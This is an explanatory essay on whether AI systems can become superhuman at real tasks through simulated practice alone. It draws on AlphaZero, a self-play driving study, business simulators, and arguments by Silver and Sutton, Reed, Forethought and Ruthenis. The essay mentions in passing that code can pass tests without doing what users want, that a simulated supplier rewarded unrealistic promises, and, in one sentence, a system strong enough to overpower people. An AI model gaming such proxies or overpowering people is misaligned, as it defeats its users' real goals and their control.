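# Whether superhuman AI capabilities require practice on real tasks or can be learned in simulation

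## What counts as practice, simulation and a real task

AI systems learn many of their skills by practice, much of it on computers instead of in the world. Some work, such as driving a car, designing a rocket or running a firm, has to succeed outside the computer. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether practice on computers can make a system better than the best humans at such work before it has done much of it. The answer affects how fast AI abilities could grow inside a laboratory and how many damaging mistakes would come with that growth.

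AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a driving program that has practised in decades' worth of simulated traffic on a digital map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to put it in a real car. In *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a team of AI agents (language models that act through software tools) runs an online shop whose customers, competitors and suppliers are all software. All three have practised only on a computer, but that doesn't settle whether any of them has practised the real task.

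The Go program has practised on its real task. The driving program has done so in part, and for the shop it is hard to say. Explaining why the three cases differ requires a few terms.

### How a system learns by practice

Practice means learning by acting, observing the result and adjusting, whether in the world or in a simulator. In AI, this is usually done through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a training algorithm adjusts it towards those that earned more reward. This loop has four steps, which the Tartu program illustrates.

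Every tenth of a second, the program receives a list of numbers describing its situation: the positions and speeds of the nearest 63 objects, the nearest 200 pieces of road edge and lane, the state of any traffic light, its own speed and the next two points on its route. It then picks an action, which is one of seven accelerations combined with one of thirteen steering angles. The simulator moves everything forward by a tenth of a second and returns a reward, which is a number. Reaching a point on the route adds 0.25 to the reward. Hitting another vehicle subtracts C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a weight between 0 and 1 that varies from driver to driver. With C at its maximum, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 2, as much as reaching eight route points adds.

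In the last step, the algorithm uses a batch of experience to slightly change the numbers inside the program. This makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than the program had predicted, and less likely if they led to less. The target is total reward over time, so a driver can learn to brake now to reach route points later.

One of the two Tartu models trained on 57 years' worth of simulated driving and the other on 630, each in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. According to Sisask and colleagues, the reason for using a simulator is that nobody could safely collect that much experience on real roads, especially with a program that starts out unable to steer.

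The loop produces a policy, the learned rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation. Under one such policy, a vehicle might brake hard when it is moving fast and a red light is 30 metres ahead. The Tartu policies are stored as roughly 600,000 numbers each, not as written instructions.

Three further terms describe how a policy performs outside its training. *Generalisation* is good performance in situations that were not in training, such as when the driving policy correctly gives way to a new arrangement of cars and buses. *Transfer* is the part of a skill learned in one setting that still works in another. The researchers moved their policies from the Tartu simulator to CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator with different maps. On one set of test routes, the policy that got further of the two covered 84% of the distance on average. Much of its steering and route-following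 had evidently transferred. But its score after penalties was only 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for an earlier self-play driver called Gigaflow, partly because Tartu and CARLA define running a red light differently. A situation is *out of distribution* if it is unlike those in training. The policy stopped halfway through some of CARLA's tight turns even though it had room to continue, and the researchers suspect that its training map had not prepared it for such turns.

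### Three kinds of training environment

Formally, a training environment is a rule that specifies, for each situation s and action a, the probability of each possible next situation s′, written P(s′ | s, a), and the reward that follows. The real world also has such a rule, which nobody knows in full. The important property of a simulator is how closely its rule matches that of the task it represents.

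An **exact simulator** has the same rules as the real task. Go consists entirely of its rules, so a game played in computer memory is a real game of Go, and AlphaZero's practice covered the whole game. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* contrasts winning at Go on a digital board, which is winning the real game, with driving a simulated car, which is a different and probably much easier problem than driving a real one.

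Formal proof is similar. A proof checker is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, and a proof that passes during training is as good as one that passes afterwards. Code with tests also belongs here, but less securely. The code really runs and the tests really pass or fail, but the tests are someone's attempt to specify what users want, and a program can pass them all without doing what users want.

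"Simulation" is an odd word for AlphaZero's training in Go, because Go played on a digital board is still real Go. AlphaZero never had to transfer its skills from a simulator to the world, so its success is weak evidence about how well such transfer works.

A *real task* is one whose success depends on the world itself, meaning physical objects, people, markets or live computer systems. Playing Go and proving a theorem are not real tasks in this sense, however hard they may be. Tasks that can be simulated exactly also tend to be *checkable tasks*, whose answers a program can mark right or wrong, such as a sum or code with tests. Zeng and colleagues contrast these with business decisions, which rarely have a single correct action that can be verified in advance and whose consequences may take months or years to appear.

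An **approximate simulator** imitates the world but differs from it in some ways. For a physical system, the builder can at least start from known laws and mostly has to choose what to leave out. The Tartu simulator leaves out a lot, representing the world as objects and lines, so there are no camera images to misread.

At first it left out grip as well. The policies learned to take sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, and the researchers had to add friction. A car can hold a bend of radius r only while v²/r stays below μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. With μ at 1, a bend of 10 metres' radius allows about 36 kilometres an hour. The researchers drew μ at random between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle and hid the value from the policy. They also scaled every steering and acceleration command by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without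 those factors, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and got nowhere. (CARLA is itself a simulator, so none of this yet shows how the policies would do in a real car.)

Domain randomisation means training a policy across many randomly varied simulators so that the real world resembles one more variation. It is meant to narrow the sim-to-real gap, the drop in performance when a policy trained in a simulator acts in the world. In an early post on its robotics research, OpenAI reported varying ninety-five properties of a simulated robot and its surroundings, from the mass of the robot's links to the height of the table, to train a policy that pushed a hockey puck around.

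The driving program has practised on the right streets and under roughly the right forces. The other drivers are harder to simulate, because in the real Tartu they are people. Simulating them requires the third kind of environment, **stand-ins for people and institutions**. These are also approximate simulators, but their builders have no equivalent of the law of friction to start from, and the substitutes they have tried differ widely from one another.

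The moving cars in the Tartu simulator stand in for human drivers, but they are copies of the program being trained, with different priorities. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that driving policies trained only with copies of themselves can settle on conventions that work among the copies but clash with human ones.

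A simulation can also be built from formulas. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software start-up over 500 days, with customers in 26 groups. Each customer has a minimum quality it will accept at a given price. It subscribes if a plan meets that minimum and may cancel if none does. The agent running the company can't see these minimums and has to infer them from sales, cancellations and simulated social media.

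Zeng and colleagues build their market from more parts. A simulated shopper enters a search query, gets a page of ordinary and sponsored results, and may click on a product and buy it. Of the 1,000 queries, 316 come from Amazon's autocomplete, and the researchers constructed the rest from product attributes. They adapted the way shoppers choose among competing products from *Capitalism II*, a commercial computer game. A game's economy has to be playable but may not be accurate. The researchers compare the behaviour of the whole market with patterns from empirical studies, which is necessary because an agent can learn regularities that exist only in the simulator, a failure they call simulator overfitting.

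A language model can also simulate the environment itself. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a model reads the agent's action, writes what the real software would have returned, including error messages, and assigns the reward. This removes the need to build a separate environment for every task, but an action then has whatever result the model generates as plausible, whether or not the real software would produce it. Chen and colleagues mostly avoid the method for similar reasons, and point to an earlier benchmark in which a language model playing a supplier could reward an agent for unrealistic promises.

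*Business Arena* (2026) describes a persistent tension in business simulation between realism and ease of scoring, because real markets have hidden state, shifting conditions and no single correct path, and a version simple enough to score easily loses much of what makes business hard. Whether the agents in charge of the simulated shop have practised running a company therefore depends on how much of that difficulty the simulator reproduces accurately.

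Most real jobs would also mix the three kinds. An AI system running a real firm would have to write code that either works or fails, move goods through a warehouse, and keep customers who might change their minds. Its practice could be close to perfect for writing code but poor for keeping customers.

### Superhuman at one task, or at most tasks

*Superhuman* means better than the best humans at a stated task. Naming the task matters because people use the same term for a chess engine and for a machine that would outdo humanity at nearly everything.

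Morris and colleagues proposed a scale in 2024 that rates narrow and general AI systems separately. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one beyond all humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale, where AlphaZero, Stockfish (a chess engine) and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) are listed as superhuman narrow systems, and a superhuman general system is marked as not yet achieved.

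Since 2024, more systems have become superhuman at narrow tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match a median human across most cognitive tasks. They define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, which is a much higher bar than outperforming the best individual. To illustrate the scale, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A system could be superhuman at Go, proofs and much of programming and still fall far short of that standard, and it could even be worse at running a shop than a competent shopkeeper.

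The narrow sense can also be hard to apply outside games. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out that it is not always clear what "superhuman" would mean when one side can gain without the other losing, and its definition relies partly on human experts to judge whether a system's play is below average. A game of Go ends with a winner, but judging a company's manager by profits requires choosing which years to count, which market to use and which other managers to compare against. A claim of superhuman management therefore needs to state its measure, such as having more cash after 500 days than the best human managers would have from the same start.

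### Three answers

The question is whether an AI system can become superhuman at real tasks, and eventually at most of them, without first practising those tasks in the world. One answer is that it cannot, because advanced skill at a real task comes only from attempting that task, failing and adjusting. Another is that understanding can replace practice, because a system that understands how a domain works can reason out what to do there, even on a first attempt. A third is that a system can do all or nearly all its practising in simulators and generalise from them to the world.

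## The case that advanced skills must be practised in the world

The view that practice in the world is unavoidable starts from the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. A child can know that a bicycle stays up because the rider steers into each wobble, and still fall off. The blogger juggins (2025), in *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, turns this difference into an argument about AI:

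1. Intelligence is generalised knowing-how, the ability to act successfully in many kinds of situation.
2. A superhuman capability is a mapping from situations to useful actions that is too complex for humans to learn.
3. A learner gets such a mapping out of the world by guessing at actions and observing what happens.
4. An AI system therefore has to learn superhuman capabilities by practising very advanced tasks, and it will make mistakes while it does.

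The definition of intelligence matters little here, because the question is what AI systems will be able to do. Some people would reject the definition, since an engineer who can explain why a bridge fell down seems to have some intelligence about bridges even if she has never built one. When a reader objected that books and schools plainly help people learn, juggins agreed that factual knowledge reduces the number of failures before someone acquires a skill, but replied that the skill is still what matters.

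The claim that the mapping is too complex for humans to learn is important because an AI system can't imitate a skill that nobody has. This reasoning is strong for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which nobody has found. It is weaker for skills that are beyond any one person only because they are so broad. No doctor can master every medical specialty, but every specialty has doctors who have mastered it and who leave records. An AI system could learn each specialty from their records and end up with a mapping that no human could learn, without having treated a patient.

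An AI system can also learn from other people's guesses and observations. In the same exchange, juggins says that most theoretical knowledge began with people trying things and writing down what happened. A system that reads the write-up gets much of the benefit without making the attempt. On this view, a system attempting something radically new gets no such help, because there is no existing knowledge to draw on. That seems too strong, because new tasks usually have a good deal in common with old ones. One commenter also suspects that existing facts already determine how to do many things that nobody has done or even thought of doing.

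A system that has to make its own attempts may not have to make them in the world. AlphaZero fits every step of the argument, but it practised entirely on a computer. Its practice became very advanced because its opponent improved as it did. Juggins also allows that a good enough simulation could replace the real task, and that a system that generalises strongly could skip some of the practice.

With those allowances, the conclusion is much narrower. A system must practise in the world whatever parts of a task no simulator reproduces well enough and no skill learned elsewhere covers. That is hard to deny, but those parts could be most of a real job or almost none of it. (The argument is not meant to reassure anyone. As juggins sees it, a system strong enough to overpower people could also kill them by accident, while attempting something it had not yet mastered.)

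### Building a superhuman skill from simpler parts

A system might also avoid practising a very advanced task by practising its parts. How much practice this saves depends on how the parts interact. Suppose a plan has ten steps with ten options at each, and only one option works at each step. A system that finds out only whether the whole plan worked could need to try all 10¹⁰ (ten billion) possible plans. If it can practise each step separately, it needs at most 10 × 10 = 100 attempts, and it can then carry out a plan that nobody has ever tried.

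The saving shrinks when the right choice at one step depends on the choice at another. If the ten steps form five interdependent pairs, the system has to try combinations within each pair, which takes up to 5 × 100 = 500 attempts. If every step depends on all the others, it again needs up to ten billion attempts.

People have prepared for new tasks by practising the parts separately. Two months before the first Moon landing in July 1969, the crew of Apollo 10 flew the mission down to about 15 kilometres above the surface, and Neil Armstrong practised the last stretch on Earth in a jet-powered trainer. The practice was itself dangerous, and in 1968 he had to eject from one of these trainers. Splitting up the task let astronauts prepare for the landing without first landing on the Moon, but they still had to fly real machines.

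Running a company looks harder to divide into separate skills. The best price for a product depends on how many customers the advertising brings in, and a competitor may respond to both. A system that had practised pricing and advertising separately would still have to learn how they affect each other. Mathematics is at the other extreme, because once a system has proved a lemma (a minor result used in a larger proof), the lemma stays true whatever the rest of the proof contains.

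### Why human judgement limits performance

AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from DeepMind, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) treats AlphaProof as an early example of how AI systems will surpass people. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

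Silver and Sutton use "experience" to mean data that a system generates by interacting with its environment. They think that imitating humans can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman at many of the important ones. One reason is that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. Human data also cannot contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered. A fixed method of generating artificial data doesn't help for long, because an improving system soon has nothing left to learn from it. Experience can keep providing new challenges as the system improves, as it did for AlphaZero, which played against itself and so faced a stronger opponent as it got better.

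Silver and Sutton's other reason concerns rewards. Developers often train language models on people's opinions of the models' answers. An expert scores a proposed action before anyone has carried it out. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement.

Suppose a system can propose either a familiar recipe for a new alloy or an odd one. An expert gives the familiar recipe 8 out of 10 and the odd one 3, but if someone made both alloys, the familiar one would score 5 for strength and the odd one 9. Training on the expert's opinion pushes the system towards the weaker alloy, and more training pushes it further that way. The system would be pushed towards the stronger alloy if it were trained on measured strength, which is a grounded reward because it comes from the consequences of the action.

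Under this argument, systems trained on human judgements are limited by what people can recognise as good in advance, which may be well above what people can do themselves. A mathematician can often follow a proof that she would never have found. The argument shows that such systems will miss good ideas that look bad to the people scoring them, and these may include many of the most valuable ideas. It doesn't establish Silver and Sutton's stronger claim, made at one point, that such systems cannot go beyond existing human knowledge.

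People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was good is reporting a consequence, whereas an expert who scores the recipe is predicting one. Silver and Sutton also list heart rate, profit, exam results and carbon dioxide levels as possible signals. They suggest using a neural network to choose and combine such signals according to what the user wants, so a person learning Spanish might have a tutor whose reward depends on Spanish exam results. A real measurement can still measure the wrong thing, and this tutor might teach exam technique instead. To correct such errors, they propose continually adjusting the combination according to how satisfied the user is.

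### Why earlier agents stayed in their simulators

One objection is that learning from experience didn't produce general AI years ago, even though reinforcement learning had already matched or beaten people at backgammon, Go, poker, StarCraft II and other games. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that these agents never progressed from simulation to reality. They attribute this to the agents having practised on games, which are closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, while real problems are open-ended and have many rewards that seem ill-defined.

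On their account, the hard part of moving from simulation to the world is that most jobs don't come with a number to minimise. This is a different complaint from saying that the simulators were inaccurate. Their list of successes includes a physical task, cooling data centres, where a DeepMind system cut Google's cooling bill by 40%, but that task has a number to minimise.

The older agents may instead have failed to carry their skills from simulation into the real world because they started with no information about it. AlphaZero began with random moves and had no information about anything outside the board. A language model starts with a great deal of information about people, objects and businesses, so the older agents' failure is weak evidence about what it could learn by practising in simulators. Silver and Sutton themselves expect the next generation of agents to combine the breadth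 that came from human data with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton call for less contact with the physical world than their emphasis on experience might suggest. They count AlphaProof's work with a proof checker as experience, although it took place entirely on a computer. They would even let a system search for stronger materials using measurements from a materials simulator as its reward.

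Silver and Sutton are stricter about mistakes that a system inherits from human data. They write that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in the objects. People moved past such ideas by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds. The materials simulator could have a similar problem, since a simulator built on a mistaken theory would reward designs that work only if the theory is true. Silver and Sutton propose that the agent build its own model of the world, plan with it, and correct it whenever its predictions fail. Much of the practice could then happen inside the model, but the agent would still need observations from the world to correct it.

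### Writing about a task and records of doing it

Tom Reed, a co-host of the 80,000 Hours podcast who previously worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, disputes the forecast that once AI systems can do AI research, they will improve themselves inside a data centre and soon be better than people at everything. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he doubts that this process would make them able to cure Alzheimer's or manage a Fortune 500 company, because they would have had no chance to practise.

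Reed's evidence that practice is necessary is how uneven AI systems are. They can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, yet they are far from able to practise law and can lose at tic-tac-toe. This would be strange if one general ability lay behind all their skills, but it is what one would expect if systems become good at whatever developers give them to practise, often in training environments built one at a time. The pattern fits Reed's claim, but it comes from systems with a limited ability to generalise, so it can't show that much stronger systems would also need practice.

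Reed next claims that AI companies lack the data their systems would need to practise most tasks, though he admits this is partly a guess. Language models train on a large share of everything people have written, but he thinks most of that writing is the wrong kind.

Descriptions, commentary and advice about a task differ from a step-by-step record of someone doing it, which shows the situation, what the person did and what happened next. For programming, the two are nearly the same, because the code that programmers have put online is the work itself. No comparable archive exists for closing a round of venture capital or negotiating with the Houthis. Reed compares training a language model for most jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He says that being able to predict every word of a political biography would not enable a system to become president.

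To illustrate the difference, he asks how good AI systems would be at programming if the internet had never existed, given the same talent and computing power. He guesses that reaching today's level would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most tasks are now in the position programming would be in without the internet.

One of Reed's examples is Dominion, a card game in which players build up their decks as they play. He says that Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes compelling advice about Dominion but isn't great at playing it, because its training favoured advice that looks good over strategies that win. He gives no match results. Dominion also has fixed rules, so a program could play it against itself millions of times, as AlphaZero did with chess. The example supports the need for practice, but that practice could happen entirely on a computer. His better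 examples have no fixed rules, such as deciding which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. He is fairly confident that no AI company has data that would help much in answering that question. He accepts that current systems could help people design drones, but he doubts that even a much later system could design a superior drone on its own without advice from the front line or the chance to see its prototypes crash.

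The line between writing about a task and recording it is also less sharp than the comparison with chess suggests. A good political biography reports what a politician did, in what circumstances and with what result, but leaves out most of what he saw and most of the options he turned down. Finished work is another intermediate case. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) gives the example of financial models in Excel, where a developer may have plenty of finished models but no record of how anyone built them. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to fill that gap by building such models as demonstrations.

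AI companies appear to agree with Reed's diagnosis, but they can address the problem without first putting their systems to work in banks. Reed considers a larger version of this approach, in which a company builds factories and has the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He argues that this would still tie progress to the real economy and would be very expensive.

Buying demonstrations has a more basic limit. A record of how bankers build financial models can teach a system to build them about as well as a banker. To surpass every banker, the system needs better examples than bankers can provide, or attempts of its own with results it can learn from. Forethought agrees that progress becomes harder at this point, because human experts can no longer supply better data and AI systems have to construct it. It expects the systems to manage this, partly by thinking for longer about each example,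 and partly because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. That is a good reason for optimism about software but a poor one for optimism about the drones, because checking the answer there involves building them and flying them in a war.

### Whether better learners would still need the data

An obvious response to a shortage of data is to improve sample efficiency, the amount of skill a system gains from each piece of experience. If it rose enough, a small amount of data might be enough. A teenager can learn to drive in some tens of hours, while the shorter of the two Tartu training runs took 57 years' worth of simulated driving. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the teenager has had many years to learn how objects and people move, but there is clearly room for improvement.

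Reed doubts that the record is encouraging. According to analyses he cites, developers get more from a given amount of computing mostly because their data has improved, and to a lesser extent because their algorithms have. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) similarly thinks it is unclear whether sample efficiency has improved much in the last few years. He credits the progress mainly to more and better data, along with the computing power used to produce it.

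Reed's main objection would hold even if the record were better. Suppose skill depends on the product e × D, where e is sample efficiency and D is the amount of relevant data. With 1,000 hours of data, a tenfold rise in e has the same effect as adding 9,000 hours, but with no data the product is zero however large e becomes. Reed believes that D is zero for most tasks of interest, or at least that no data exists in a form companies could readily use.

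AlphaZero started with no human games and made its own data by playing itself. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of making data, in which developers use computing power to generate attempts, use a checking program to find the good ones and train the model on those. A lack of existing data therefore prevents learning only if the system also has nowhere adequate to generate more. Reed argues separately that simulations cannot supply the missing data. His point about sample efficiency depends on that argument, because if simulations were adequate, a data centre with no data on a task could generate its own by practising in them.

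A sample-efficient system could also collect the data it lacks from outside the data centre. This is Forethought's main reply to the worry about data, although it does not name Reed. Automated researchers would first design a learning algorithm at least as efficient as a human. Companies would then need only as many examples of each job as a person learns from, and could gather them in a few months.

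Forethought replies by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the algorithm that produced AlphaZero's chess player also produced its Go player. Forethought therefore expects an algorithm developed on virtual tasks to work on real ones as well. AlphaZero is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the algorithm had an exact simulator and unlimited attempts in both games, and a real job may offer neither. Forethought's other example, human learning, is better evidence. It evolved among hunters on the savannah, and people now use it to learn string theory, so an efficient learner can evidently go far beyond the problems that shaped it.

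High sample efficiency may not be necessary for much office work. MBI Deep Dives' *Automation's Asymptote*, an investor's newsletter sympathetic to Reed, reports Patel's argument that developers can spread the cost of inefficient training over billions of uses. A law firm has to train each new lawyer, but an AI company can train one model and run as many copies as it likes. This makes extensive practice worth paying for, provided it is available.

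Like Reed, Forethought expects AI systems to learn from the world eventually. It expects them to become expert in thousands of fields after they leave the data centre, by learning from data about each. The two disagree about whether AI systems can become excellent learners beforehand. Reed doubts that researchers confined to a data centre could tell a better learning algorithm from a worse one without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Forethought answers that they would have some real tasks for testing, and that AI research is itself one.

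## The case that understanding a domain can replace practice in it

People often get something right the first time because they understand how it works. Someone who knows that mixing bleach and ammonia produces a poisonous gas can avoid doing it without ever having tried it. In *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues that a mind could in principle work out any skill this way. He thinks a superintelligent system would do this well enough to succeed on its first try in a domain outside its training, such as social manipulation or even nanotechnology. If he is right, Reed's worry that AI companies have no practice data for most jobs would matter much less, because a system would only need to know enough about how each job works.

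### Deriving a skill from the rules

Ruthenis starts from heuristics, or rules of thumb. He treats a heuristic as a recorded correlation: in environment E, for someone with goal G, action A is likely to work. In symbols, a heuristic takes an environment and a goal and returns an action:

(E, G) → A

Anyone who thinks practice is essential has to say that finding A also takes a set of training scenarios, T, showing what various actions led to. Ruthenis replies that T is redundant. Someone who knows E already knows what each action leads to, so T only repeats part of it:

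P(A works | E, G, T) = P(A works | E, G)

His example is tic-tac-toe. Suppose you forgot the game and someone explained the rules again. You would probably see at a glance that the centre is a good opening move, because it keeps the most options open. Four of the eight winning lines pass through the centre, compared with three through each corner and two through each remaining square. You wouldn't have to play imaginary games of random moves to find this out.

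The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning supports him. Let V(s) be the highest total reward that a system can expect from situation s. For a task that eventually ends,

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next situations s′, and R is the reward for reaching them. The best action is whichever a gives the maximum. The equation contains the rules of the environment and the reward, but no record of anyone's past attempts.

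Tic-tac-toe has fewer than 6,000 positions, so a computer can solve it in a moment by working backwards from the finished games, without playing anyone. The solution improves on what one can see at a glance. If both sides play perfectly, every opening leads to a draw, but a corner opening leaves the opponent only one safe reply out of eight, while the centre leaves four. The corner is therefore better against a careless opponent. Ruthenis claims only that the centre is a pretty good move.

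### Why practice seems indispensable

Practice may be dispensable in principle, but people still rely on it heavily. One reason Ruthenis gives is that we don't start out knowing the rules of most real environments, and trying things out is often the easiest way to discover them.

His other reason is that human deliberate reasoning is slow. It evolved recently, and he thinks the brain gives it fewer resources than the older systems that produce quick reactions. Someone who tried to reason out each muscle movement in a fight would be too slow and would lose. A superintelligent system would by definition have more resources for deliberate reasoning, so he expects it to depend on practice much less than humans do.

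Ruthenis adds that practice can't teach anyone a task where failure is lethal, yet people have succeeded at some of these tasks. But survivors can learn from someone else's death, which weakens the argument. For example, people could learn that death cap mushrooms are poisonous by seeing a neighbour die after eating one.

### Experiments in place of attempts

When Ruthenis published his argument on the LessWrong forum, one commenter called it a straw man. The commenter wrote that people who stress practice don't think theory is useless, only that some contact with reality is necessary, even in deadly domains. Ruthenis agreed that people believe in the need for practice to different degrees, but maintained that his argument still applies because the belief comes from confusing practical experience with knowing how the environment works. In his view, experience is useful only for learning how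 the environment works.

The commenter also noted that Ruthenis had not named one major physical technology developed without hands-on trials. Ruthenis replied that engineers could in principle get a rocket right on the first launch without building full-scale prototypes, because they could learn the physics they needed from small experiments, including ones that involve no rockets. He said they don't work this way because it would usually cost far too much.

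The first atomic bombs are a fair test of this reply, because the same project, with the same physics, needed a full trial for one design and not for the other. Nobody had exploded a uranium bomb before the one that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. Its designers had measured how uranium reacts with neutrons and had brought pieces of it close to a chain reaction, and they trusted the simple design enough to skip a full test. They didn't trust the plutonium design, which had to squeeze a ball of metal evenly from every side, so they exploded one in the New Mexico desert three weeks before Hiroshima.

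Ruthenis's reply also narrows his claim, because a system that runs small experiments is still learning from the world, even though it isn't practising the real task. A system confined to a data centre could succeed at nanotechnology only if existing data contained what those experiments would have shown. Ruthenis suspects that it nearly does, and points to AlphaFold, which predicted protein shapes from data biologists already had.

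The commenter also argued that, outside fields such as pure mathematics, contact with reality is necessary because we can know physical things only to a limited precision. Ruthenis replied that, if so, no technology could exceed that precision, however it was designed. This reply overlooks feedback. Nobody can predict the heat loss of a draughty house to within one per cent, but a thermostat keeps the house at a steady temperature by measuring the temperature and adjusting the heating. A system that keeps measuring and correcting can work with less precise predictions, but it depends on those measurements.

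### Practice as information and practice as computation

Distinguishing two functions of practice resolves much of the disagreement. Practice gives a learner information about an unknown environment, and it is also how the learner does the computation that turns known rules into skill.

A cook can't discover that a new oven runs hot at the back by thinking about the recipe. The cook has to bake something in it or put a thermometer inside. The thermometer supports Ruthenis, since it provides the information without any baking, but someone still has to take the measurement in that oven.

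Learning to play Go well requires only computation. The rules are short, and AlphaZero had all of them before its first game, so it could not learn any fact about Go from self-play that the rules did not already imply. AlphaZero still needed millions of games to play well, because Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and no computer could calculate the value V(s) of every one. Self-play produced a good approximation of V(s) by concentrating on the positions that competent players are likely to reach.

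Go also shows that Ruthenis's argument is ambiguous about what it means to know the "structure" of an environment. If the structure is just the rules, a beginner at Go knows it completely and still plays badly. If it includes everything that follows from the rules, such as which moves win, knowing it guarantees skill, but learning it is at least as hard as learning to play. Ruthenis is right that someone who knows the rules gains no further information by playing, but they may still need to compute what follows from the rules, and playing is one way to do that.

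In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2024) reviews how people and AI systems learn without new observations. She argues that they can learn something new from information they already have because thinking puts it into a form they can use. For example, it is much easier to see whether a number is even when it is written in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones. Minds with limited time and memory can't draw every conclusion as soon as they have the premises, so they have to draw conclusions when they need them.

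One of her examples is Galileo's reasoning about falling objects. If heavy stones fell faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster. Because of this contradiction, Galileo could reject the theory without dropping anything. Nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone that objects near the Earth's surface accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second every second, because that rate depends on the Earth's mass and size, and someone had to measure it.

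Lombrozo also describes AI systems that use a model of their environment to generate imagined experience and then train a policy on it. This practice can take place entirely on a computer, though the policy may inherit the model's mistakes.

In principle, then, practice needs to happen in the real world only when the world supplies information, but running an experiment is sometimes also easier than computing its result. One of Ruthenis's critics pointed out that most physical systems are far too complicated to simulate from the basic laws, so engineers use coarser models and need experiments to construct them. Newton's laws are a good coarse model for planets, but rocket engines have no equally simple one. Engineers working on the F-1 engine, which later powered the Moon rocket, knew the laws of fluid motion but couldn't solve the equations for that engine. When its burning fuel kept becoming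 unstable, they set off small bombs inside running engines to see whether the flame would settle down.

Another critic made a similar point about nanotechnology. An exact description of n interacting particles, each with two possible states, can require 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles this is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It can be much easier to build the structure and measure it. The critic expected a superintelligent system to still need some experiments, but far fewer than people do, since it could measure a library of small structures and predict many others from them. Chemists can often use approximations instead of the exact calculation, though they generally need experiments to check which approximations to trust.

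### How far expertise could exceed the human level

Human experts show how the two functions of practice combine. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), uses research on human expertise to ask how much better an AI system could become. He divides expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once what to do. In an unfamiliar situation, such as rescuing someone trapped in an awkward place, the firefighter imagines attaching a harness at various points and considers whether each would put dangerous force on the person's body. The firefighter relies on recognised patterns to decide what to include in the simulation.

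People acquire those patterns through practice, but only when they get good feedback. Sotala cites a comparison of professions that found that weather forecasters and chess masters develop real expertise, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists mostly don't. A forecaster faces the same kind of question every day and soon learns the answer, whereas an intelligence analyst faces a different question each time and may never find out who was right. This is a problem for the view that AI systems must learn real jobs by doing them, since in some jobs decades of practice teach people little.

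Sotala thinks AI systems could be far better than people at mental simulation. According to research he cites, people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is limited, whereas computer models can contain thousands of variables. A system could also investigate several parts of a question at once and share the results between them.

Even modest improvements might be enough to matter. Sotala's evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament whose best participants became known as superforecasters. The project scored forecasts on yes-or-no questions by 2(p − o)², where p is the probability given to "yes" and o is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. After the first year, superforecasters averaged 0.25 and other participants 0.37. Someone would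 get the superforecasters' average by giving the right answer a probability of about 65% every time, and the other participants' average by giving it about 57%. Superforecasters were also more accurate when forecasting 300 days ahead than other participants were when forecasting 100 days ahead.

Superforecasters had no special expertise in most of the subjects they made forecasts about, so their success is some evidence that general reasoning can replace practice in a particular field. But they did practice forecasting, by making many forecasts and learning how each turned out, and they read about the subject of each question.

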